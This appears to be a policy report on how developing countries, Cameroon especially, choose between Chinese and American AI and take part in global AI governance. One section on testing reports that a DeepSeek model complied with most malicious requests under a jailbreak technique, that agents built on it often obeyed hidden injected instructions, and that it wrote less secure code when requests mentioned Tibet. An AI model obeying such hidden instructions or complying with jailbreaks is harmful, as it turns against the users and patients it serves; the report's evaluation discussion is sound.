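In *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, published in January 2026, Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated that people in Africa used the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. It put DeepSeek's market share at about 18% in Ethiopia and 17% in Zimbabwe.

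Microsoft based its estimates of AI use on anonymised data from its own products, adjusted for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. The method is weak in countries where most people go online with an Android phone, because Microsoft's data come mainly from Windows computers. It also misses models that people run on their own machines. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and has an interest in showing Washington a growing Chinese threat, but the regional pattern is plausible because DeepSeek's chatbot is free.

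Downloads suggest a much larger Chinese lead among developers. Alibaba's Qwen models had reached nearly one billion downloads by August 2026, according to a report cited by Chatham House. DigitalToday reported that developers have published more adapted versions of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, than of Google's and Meta's models combined. These figures do not measure how many people use a model, because one company's servers may download the same file thousands of times, or how much of the activity is African.

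### Tests of censorship and safety

Chinese models avoid some political subjects. In research published in 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused to answer more than a third of them, while the American models GPT and Llama refused less than 3%.

Safety matters to a hospital choosing between Chinese and American models. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey harmful instructions that testers had hidden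 in the material the agents were given. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad, so a test by a country that sells neither kind of model would be more convincing.

A model run locally keeps what it learned in training. In 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike tested a copy of DeepSeek's R1 model by asking it to write computer programs. About 19% of the programs had serious security flaws under ordinary conditions, but the share rose to 27% when the request mentioned an industrial system in Tibet. An official who tested only the model's views on China would have missed this problem. CrowdStrike could not establish the cause but thought it might be an unintended side effect of political training.

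Open weights do allow others to correct a model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. The China specialist Samm Sacks, cited by Semafor, says that Chinese models do not censor uniformly and that some answer questions abroad that they would refuse in China. Western models have built-in biases too, and users have far less power to change them when the model is closed.

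Newer models have replaced all the ones tested, so the results may differ today. A health ministry should repeat the relevant tests on the version it plans to buy, in the languages its patients speak. Tests for hidden instructions are more relevant to a clinic in Yaoundé than tests about Taiwan, because a patient's uploaded document might contain such instructions, while questions about Taiwan will seldom come up.

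### The American AI stack

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies apply with a "full-stack" package, which must include chips and data-centre equipment, systems for managing data, AI models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health or farming. Each group names the countries it wants to sell to and says who will build, own and run the data centres. The package must comply with American export controls.

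If the US government selects a package, its agencies can help finance the sale. The Export-Import Bank offers loans and guarantees, the Development Finance Corporation can invest or insure against political risks, and a third agency pays for feasibility studies. Most of this support is credit that the buyer or the project has to repay. Like many Chinese loans, it is largely what the OECD calls "tied", meaning that it finances purchases from the lending country's own companies.

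The administration added two offers in February 2026. A "Tech Corps" within the Peace Corps, the American volunteer service, would send people with technical skills to help partner countries use AI. The second would include partner countries' own technology companies in the packages. A Cameroonian data-centre company could benefit more from this than from any training course, because it would earn money from the system and learn to run it.

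A country with few engineers has good reasons to choose a full stack. The parts work together, one group of companies is responsible when something fails, and the buyer gets some of the most capable models. The hospital in Yaoundé that could not adjust the threshold of its X-ray software might do better with a supported service than with free model weights and nobody to run them.

The programme is also meant to spread American standards. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting American "hardware, models, software, applications, and standards" to countries willing to join an American AI alliance, and warned that they would otherwise turn to rivals. Washington is thus openly pursuing what it has accused China of. A State Department spokesperson told Semafor that Chinese promises of partnership lead to dependency on Chinese infrastructure and "substandard Chinese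 technical standards".

The biggest buyers of American AI equipment among developing countries have been rich ones. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia. A more relevant example for Cameroon is Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa. In 2025 it planned to install Nvidia chips in South Africa, and later in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, and rent out the computing power. An African company would then own the equipment and serve African customers, but the chips would still be American.

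Critics of the bundle argue that taking every layer from one group of companies will make it hard for a country to replace any of them, and that one political decision in Washington could affect them all.

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Fable and Mythos models because it feared that foreign military intelligence services might misuse American AI. The company could not verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but in July only some trusted American organisations could use Mythos. Semafor reported severe disruption to foreign companies and governments.

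A hospital using either model would have lost access through no fault of its own. Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Fortune (2026) that the order was "a great move for China". The order probably did more than any speech in Shanghai to make open weights appealing to developing countries.

### China's own limits on exporting models

China has also begun to treat its best models as strategic assets. According to The Straits Times, its Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) by early July 2026 to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. On 17 July, Xi urged the Shanghai conference to encourage open source and oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI.

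On 16 October two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of export bans and restrictions. According to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster explained that a large model would count as restricted if it met any of these conditions:

- its developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it
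- it has more than 2 trillion parameters
- it is among the ten most capable in the world
- its training data include what China classifies as "important data".

Models trained on "core data", a higher category, could not leave the country. Companies would have to register before exporting a listed technology. The ministries invited comments on the draft until 15 November.

Kimi K3 is large enough to fall under the proposal. Most small models that a hospital or university could run on its own computers would not fall under it unless they contain important data.

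The draft does not restrict online access through apps, websites or direct connections to the company's servers, but it controls the transfer of a model to servers abroad (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). It therefore controls the kind of access that would give a country more independence. Anyone in Cameroon could go on sending data to a Chinese company's servers, but Beijing would have a say over whether a Cameroonian ministry could obtain the newest large model and run it on its own servers.

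The Chinese government does not seem to want to end open releases. According to the same social media account, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration by 22 October and could publish and license models abroad. Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 the same month, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). But the government could still delay a release by withholding approval.

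Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to release fewer open models. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that training is becoming more expensive, which makes paid closed models more tempting, and that more powerful models are riskier to release. She also thinks open models give China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology, so Beijing has a reason to want companies to keep releasing them.

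### American restrictions and the lag of open models

The United States can also slow the release of Chinese AI models. In 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment used to make them. Chinese companies have their own chips and software, but Shah told Fortune that the controls had kept them from matching the most advanced technology. If the controls delay new models, countries that rely on open Chinese ones will have to wait longer for them.

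The best open models have come close to the best closed ones. In August 2026, Kimi K3 ranked third on the Vals Index of AI models, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models, according to Chatham House.

Longer gaps between releases would leave users of open models further behind. If a new open model starts three months behind the best closed ones, its users will be nine months behind if the next one arrives after six months, and 15 months behind if it takes a year. Few people would notice a 15-month lag when translating letters, but it could be far too long for a bank defending itself against attackers who have the latest models.

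In October the United States also ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). It had earlier accused Moonshot of copying the abilities of American models by training Kimi K3 on their answers, and had threatened sanctions. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The order does not bind a Cameroonian bank, but if the United States sanctioned Moonshot, a bank that does business in dollars might be reluctant to use even a free copy of the company's model.

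A ministry can reduce this risk by choosing among open models from both countries. Chinese developers dominate downloads, but American companies publish open models too, such as Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5, which Chatham House describes as a break with the American pattern. *Chinese President Xi Jinping urges equitable development at Shanghai AI forum* (Lim and Lim, 2026) reports a consultant's summary of the choice as one between affordable open systems such as DeepSeek and closed American models that tie the user to repeated upgrades. That comparison leaves out American open models, which may suit a buyer worried about sanctions.

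### Standards that spread without a vote

A widely used product can set a standard without a committee's approval, because developers write software for it, universities teach it, and later products have to work with it. Semafor compares China's free models with its cheap solar panels and electric cars, which helped set industry standards. IDSA quotes a Chinese observer's prediction that widely adopted Chinese platforms would become the "mother ship" for everything built on them.

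The best-established example in AI is the format that OpenAI, an American company, designed for sending requests to its models. So many developers used it that competitors, including DeepSeek, made their own services compatible. No government voted on the format, but it has been useful to buyers because a programmer in Douala can often move an application from OpenAI to DeepSeek by changing a few lines of code.

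Other defaults make switching harder. Much AI software depends on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, so a ministry that bought Huawei's chips would have to adapt or replace some of its programs. Defaults in a model's behaviour are harder to notice. If a model answers poorly in Fulfulde, staff will learn to write to it in French, and the supplier will see little demand for Fulfulde.

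Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines took part in China's programme for exporting digital infrastructure, but they based their own rules on domestic traditions and on ideas from the European Union and the UN, according to research that IDSA cites. This is convincing evidence against the claim that buyers of Chinese equipment will copy Chinese regulation. Suppliers may still influence what a system records, because a country can pass a European-style data law and keep the supplier's default settings.

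Competition gives buyers some power over those settings. A ministry that can choose between Moonshot, Google and OpenAI can demand local testing or better support for a language, and buy from another company if one refuses. The more expensive it is to switch, the less power the ministry has. Suppose moving to a rival would cost €120,000 in retraining staff and checking results. On a three-year contract, the present supplier could then charge up to €40,000 a year more than the rival before switching would save the ministry money.

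The ministry can make switching models easier by keeping a few hundred real questions from its staff and patients, in each language they use, with answers that local experts have checked. It could then test a new model in days instead of months. It should also own the examples it uses for fine-tuning, so that it can adapt another model if China or the United States cuts off access to the first.

Small countries can often find a local company to adapt an open model, though they will not get special versions of large models just by asking. A ministry can also put its conditions in the tender. If a supplier has to publish which patients it tested its software on to win a contract in Yaoundé, it can offer the same information in Libreville and N'Djamena at almost no extra cost. One buyer's condition can therefore spread to other countries, much as a seller's default does.

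## The India summit, the African Union and BRICS

Developing countries have also tried to set the AI agenda through groups of their own. India hosted a global summit in February 2026, the African Union (AU) has an AI strategy for the continent, and the leaders of BRICS, a bloc of large emerging economies, issued a statement on AI governance in 2025. A small country like Cameroon can still have little say in such a group if a larger developing country drafts the text.

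### How India prepared its summit

The AI Impact Summit took place in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the first in a developing country. About 600,000 people attended, including 22 heads of state or government. Many speakers wanted developing countries to be co-creators of AI rather than consumers, according to the South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026). Cameroon's minister made much the same demand in Shanghai five months later.

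India divided the preparations among seven working groups. The one closest to Cameroon's concerns dealt with "democratizing AI resources", meaning wider access to compute, data, models and skilled people. According to the Government of India's *Administrative Circular for the 1st Virtual Meeting* (2025), governments and international organisations held the group's first meeting online on 6 November 2025, for 90 minutes. India's summit secretariat wrote the background note beforehand and presented the group's priorities and deliverables before anyone else spoke. The agenda left 55 minutes for discussion, which would give 20 speakers less than three minutes each. Participants then had one week to send written comments.

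Cameroon could have taken part at almost no cost because nobody had to travel, and the meeting started at one in the afternoon, Yaoundé time. But a week is too short for a ministry to consult its hospitals and universities. The note's three questions were also all about access, affordability and sharing infrastructure. A separate group on safe and trusted AI was responsible for testing.

More than 100 countries took part in the seven groups, according to the Indian government's Press Information Bureau. That is a large number for an informal process, but it does not show how many of those countries changed a text.

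The declaration's wording was almost settled before the New Delhi summit opened. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which officials sent to EU governments on 10 February, is nearly identical to the final version. India had labelled the draft "revised", so some governments had probably commented on an earlier one. India does not appear to have published that earlier draft or the comments, which makes it impossible to tell which government secured which change.

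### What the declaration contains and who endorsed it

The final text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), contains no specific commitments and uses "voluntary" ten times in fewer than 1,000 words.

On access, governments "recognize the importance" of making AI resources more affordable and "take note" of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. In diplomacy, taking note of a document means acknowledging that it exists. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the charter itself. The Carnegie Endowment therefore overstates the charter's status by calling it a collective commitment adopted in the declaration.

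The word "standards" does not appear. The closest thing to standards is the Trusted AI Commons, an online collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone may adapt. If someone contributed a shared test for tuberculosis software, it would help the hospital in Yaoundé, but no supplier would have to use it.

The 92 names on the ministry's list are 90 states, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (a UN agency). The breakdown of the states by UN regional group is surprising for a summit about the Global South.

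| UN regional group | Member states | Endorsed the declaration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 12 | 22% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 24 | 44% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 13 | 39% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 16 | 70% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 25 | 86% |

All 27 members of the European Union endorsed the declaration. Cameroon, Nigeria, South Africa and the AU did not, although the AU's Commission had endorsed the statement from the Paris summit a year earlier.

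Absence from the list does not prove that a government objected. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* reported that about 118 countries took part in the summit, so nearly 30 attended without endorsing the declaration. Some may have lacked instructions from home. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days after the summit, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Cameroon could presumably have done the same, but it would have had no influence over the wording.

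### Safety and the role of companies

Singh and colleagues counted the references to AI safety in each summit's declaration and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi, where governments wrote of "secure" and "trustworthy" AI instead. The count is crude, but the change was probably deliberate. The United States and Britain had refused to endorse the Paris statement but endorsed India's.

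Winning broad support required vague wording. The news agency AFP reported criticism that the declaration was too general to protect the public, according to UNN's *86 countries signed a declaration on safe artificial intelligence*.

India's supporters can rightly reply that earlier summits neglected whether AI reaches farmers and patients at all, but untested software is a problem for development as well as safety. Using the word "safety" would have given a delegate from Yaoundé something to quote elsewhere, even though it would not have created a duty to test.

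Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam AI, made their own voluntary commitments to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in neglected languages and cultures. The second commitment could help Cameroon more than the declaration if one of the companies tested its model in Fulfulde. The South Centre expects companies to report their progress through an existing framework, which is also voluntary.

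Some critics thought companies gained more from the summit than India's people did. *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means* (Chandrasekhar and Ávila, 2026) describes a continuing trend of Global South countries offering their resources, land and access to their populations to help AI companies grow. Its clearest example is Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains that India joined during the summit. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser in the American delegation, said Washington wanted the world to use "the American AI stack" (Basu).

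However, most of the money announced was Indian. The conglomerates Reliance and Adani pledged $110 billion and $100 billion respectively, which alone accounts for the summit's headline figure of more than $200 billion. They plan to spend it over seven to ten years, mainly on data centres in India.

### What India has delivered since

The most concrete result is the Global AI Impact Commons, an online collection of AI projects that have already helped people. Each entry lists a project's results and partners, and the money and staff it needed. One entry describes Adalat AI, a system that Indian courts use and that is now being tested in Africa. Singh and colleagues think the system transfers well because it needs few resources and many African countries share India's common-law tradition. In Cameroon, only the two English-speaking regions have that tradition, so the system would be a partial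 fit there.

Singh and colleagues warn that the collection will decay without permanent staff and funding, and suggest adding failed projects to it. Records of these would be especially useful to a small ministry, because suppliers rarely advertise their failures.

Progress elsewhere is harder to measure. The OECD's partnership on AI planned to contribute tools to the Trusted AI Commons, according to the OECD's *Summary statement of the GPAI Co-Chairs* (2026). In October, India became one of ten pilot countries in an ITU programme for sharing AI know-how, according to IANS's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026). In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, the non-profit Partnership on AI promised to track whether governments and companies keep their summit commitments.

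The series has no permanent institution to do this. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) notes that its governance is informal, its secretariat is temporary and each host sets the agenda. India used that power to move attention towards developing countries, and Switzerland, which hosts the next summit in Geneva in 2027, can move it back. Cameroon's best chance of influencing that summit is to write to the Swiss organisers before they circulate their first draft.

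### The African Union's strategy and the missing money

Cameroon has a stronger position in the AU, because it is one of 55 members and the larger ones have no veto. The AU Commission prepared the Continental AI Strategy with experts, African communications ministers considered it in June 2024, and the AU's Executive Council endorsed it in July. Cameroon's minister therefore had a seat while the text could still be changed, though there is no public account of her government changing it.

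The strategy calls on governments to build skills, data and infrastructure, reduce risks, attract investment and work together. This guidance is not legally binding. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, was for setting up institutions, writing national strategies and raising money. Larger projects are due to start in 2028. Cameroon's national strategy will still be a draft when the first phase ends, unless the government finishes it within weeks.

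In April 2025 governments adopted a separate text, the Africa Declaration on AI, at a summit in Kigali. Rwanda hosted the summit with the World Economic Forum, a Swiss organisation that brings together companies and governments. The declaration announced an Africa AI Fund of $60 billion from public, private and charitable sources. That is 20 times the size of the global fund that the UN Secretary-General has proposed, and the AU's annual budget is well under $1 billion.

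The $60 billion is best treated as a target, because the fund does not appear to have published a list of contributors or a record of any spending. *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, still described the fund as an "emerging" mechanism ten months after the Kigali summit.

| Programme | Announced or allocated | Spent, according to published figures |
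|---|---|---|
| Africa AI Fund | $60 billion | None published |
| UN Global Fund for AI | $3 billion proposed | None; still a proposal |
| Company pledges at the India summit | Over $200 billion | No total published |
| India's government budget for AI, year to March 2026 | ₹20 billion (about $215 million) | ₹3.79 billion (about $41 million) |

The Indian budget figures come from *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, published in India's World. India had a ministry to spend the money and a large technology industry, but still used only 19% of the allocation. Dozens of governments would first have to agree on a new continental fund's rules, staff and projects, so even a well-financed fund would probably start slowly.

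A common African position on AI would cost far less than the fund. The AU already adopted one in January 2024 on how international law applies in cyberspace, which gave African diplomats an agreed text to defend at the UN. African governments also used their telecommunications union to agree on AI proposals for ITU's conference in Doha. But the AU does not appear to have published an equivalent for the UN's dialogue on AI governance or for the ISO and IEC committee. The UN consultations before May 2027 are an obvious occasion for one.

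### BRICS and its statement of 2025

The South Centre counts 11 BRICS members: Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, the bloc's leaders adopted a statement on the global governance of AI. Brazil, which held the chair that year, led the negotiations, and every member had to agree. Cameroon is not a member and took no part in the negotiations.

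The leaders wanted AI governance to centre on the UN and to respect each state's sovereignty and national laws. They asked that governments and UN agencies help develop technical specifications, and that national standards bodies work together. They also warned against standards that keep small companies and developing economies out of the market. These requests are close to those of Cameroon's minister, but more specific. However, the statement is not binding, and ISO and IEC are not obliged to act on it.

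Several BRICS members have well-staffed standards bodies that propose texts and name experts in the AI committee. They could invite an engineer from a smaller country to help lead a project without waiting for ISO to change its rules.

BRICS leaders met again in New Delhi in September 2026. In their declaration, they recognised AI's "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development, according to Zhang (2026), in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*. Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026) explained that Xi Jinping promoted open-source AI at the summit, while India prefers its own path between Washington and Beijing.

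Seven of the 11 BRICS members had signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July, including Brazil and South Africa but not India. All of the members except South Africa endorsed India's summit declaration.

According to India's World, India chose to stay out of WAICO because it was worried about Chinese influence in critical technologies and had poor relations with China. Indian companies are less cautious, and some start-ups build a product with a leading American model and then switch to a cheaper Chinese one.

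The members also want different things from AI rules. China wants to export models and equipment. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want to keep buying American chips for their data centres. Russia and Iran, which are under Western sanctions, want fewer restrictions on technology. Ethiopia mostly buys its technology from abroad. They can all support a statement on sovereignty and development, but a detailed rule on chip exports or surveillance would divide them.

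### Cooperation on a smaller scale

Sharma and Munga propose that developing countries concentrate on practical projects, and they draw on earlier attempts that had mixed results. From the 1970s, Brazil shared its successful savannah farming techniques with countries including Mozambique, Ghana and Senegal. Yields improved in some areas, but the methods did not always suit African conditions, and the original model contributed to soil damage and water shortages. Farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia then developed versions that needed less water. X-ray software from another developing country would also need to be adapted for use in Yaoundé.

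India's Pan-African e-Network linked African universities and hospitals to Indian ones for teaching and medical advice. It transferred some technology, but Sharma and Munga blame its top-down structure for bureaucracy, delays and confusion over who was responsible for what.

For computing power, they compare three models:

- **India:** Private companies own about 18,000 AI chips, and the government decides who may use them and at what price. It pays up to 40% of the cost for start-ups and researchers, and all of it for start-ups that build foundational models. In return it takes a stake of roughly 2% to 4% in the companies.
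- **Brazil:** The government owns a supercomputer at a public research institute and gives access mainly to academics.
- **South Africa:** A public computing centre also serves researchers in neighbouring countries through the Southern African Development Community.

India's model could work in Cameroon on a much smaller scale. Renting 50 chips all year at an assumed €2 an hour each would cost €876,000, and a 40% subsidy would cost the government about €350,000. South Africa's model may suit the region better, but Cameroon does not belong to the Southern African group. Central African governments would have to set up their own centre or negotiate access.

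Sharing data is cheaper still. More than 30 institutions in Latin America and the Caribbean have contributed to LatAm-GPT, a regional language model coordinated by Chile. They keep control of their data and license it for agreed uses. Cameroon, Nigeria and Chad could do the same with recordings in Fulfulde, which people speak in all three countries. They could start with a dataset and leave the model for later, since it is not yet clear how well LatAm-GPT performs or whether it can pay for itself.

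Sharma and Munga recommend building on existing projects, setting up working groups with a deadline and a practical task, and agreeing on funding early. They warn that cooperation without domestic funding may deepen a country's dependence. The warning applies to Cameroon, which has so far attracted partners faster than it has provided its own funding.

### Do developing countries want the same rules?

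Developing countries agree most easily when they are asking richer countries for something, such as money, training or cheaper access, but their interests diverge when a rule would burden some of them.

| Possible rule | Who would gain most | Who might resist |
|---|---|---|
| Medical AI must pass tests on local patients | Countries that import it | Exporters, including Chinese and Indian companies |
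| Personal data must stay in the country | Large markets with their own data centres | Countries that want to host their neighbours' data; small countries that rent computing abroad |
| Data centres must limit their use of water and power | People in areas with shortages | Governments competing for investment |
| Fewer controls on chip exports | China, Russia, Iran | Countries that already have favoured access to American chips |

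India produces nearly 20% of the world's data but has about 3% of its data-centre capacity, and it has offered cloud companies a long tax holiday to build more data centres there. The Hindi newspaper Patrika's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) asked whether the country would own the technology or become a digital back office for foreign companies. Either way, India now has a stake in low taxes, reliable chip supplies and rules that let foreign customers send their data there.

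Hosting data centres also uses scarce water. Singh and colleagues report that Indian data centres may use 358 billion litres in 2030, up from 150 billion in 2025, and that most are in cities already short of water. They also put consumption at 25.5 million litres per megawatt a year. At that rate, 150 billion litres would require almost 6,000 megawatts of data centres, several times what India had in 2025, so the totals probably include water used by power stations. Even much lower water use would matter in a city that rations water.

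Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, plans a one-gigawatt data centre with OpenAI. At full power it would use roughly as much electricity in a year as Cameroon generates, so Cameroon has little reason to compete for such projects. It needs small models that keep working during power cuts, and fair terms when it rents computing power from abroad.

The two governments could still agree on some rules. A common measure of how much energy a model uses would help India protect its grid and help Cameroon choose software that runs on modest equipment. They would find it harder to agree on whose courts can order a data centre in Mumbai to hand over a Cameroonian patient's records, because India, like any host country, would want its own law to apply.

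They may also differ on timing. At the UN dialogue in July 2026, India's junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, argued that the Global South must first close its capacity gaps to take part meaningfully in AI governance, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). India can accept that order because it already has experts in the committees and has hosted a summit, but a smaller country cannot.

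Cameroon's most useful allies will therefore depend on the subject. Kenya, Bangladesh and other importers of medical software have reason to support local testing, whichever organisations they belong to. Nigeria and Chad share a language with Cameroon that AI companies neglect. The Group of 77 can speak for all of them when it asks for money, but a proposal that would disadvantage India or China needs support from a smaller group first.
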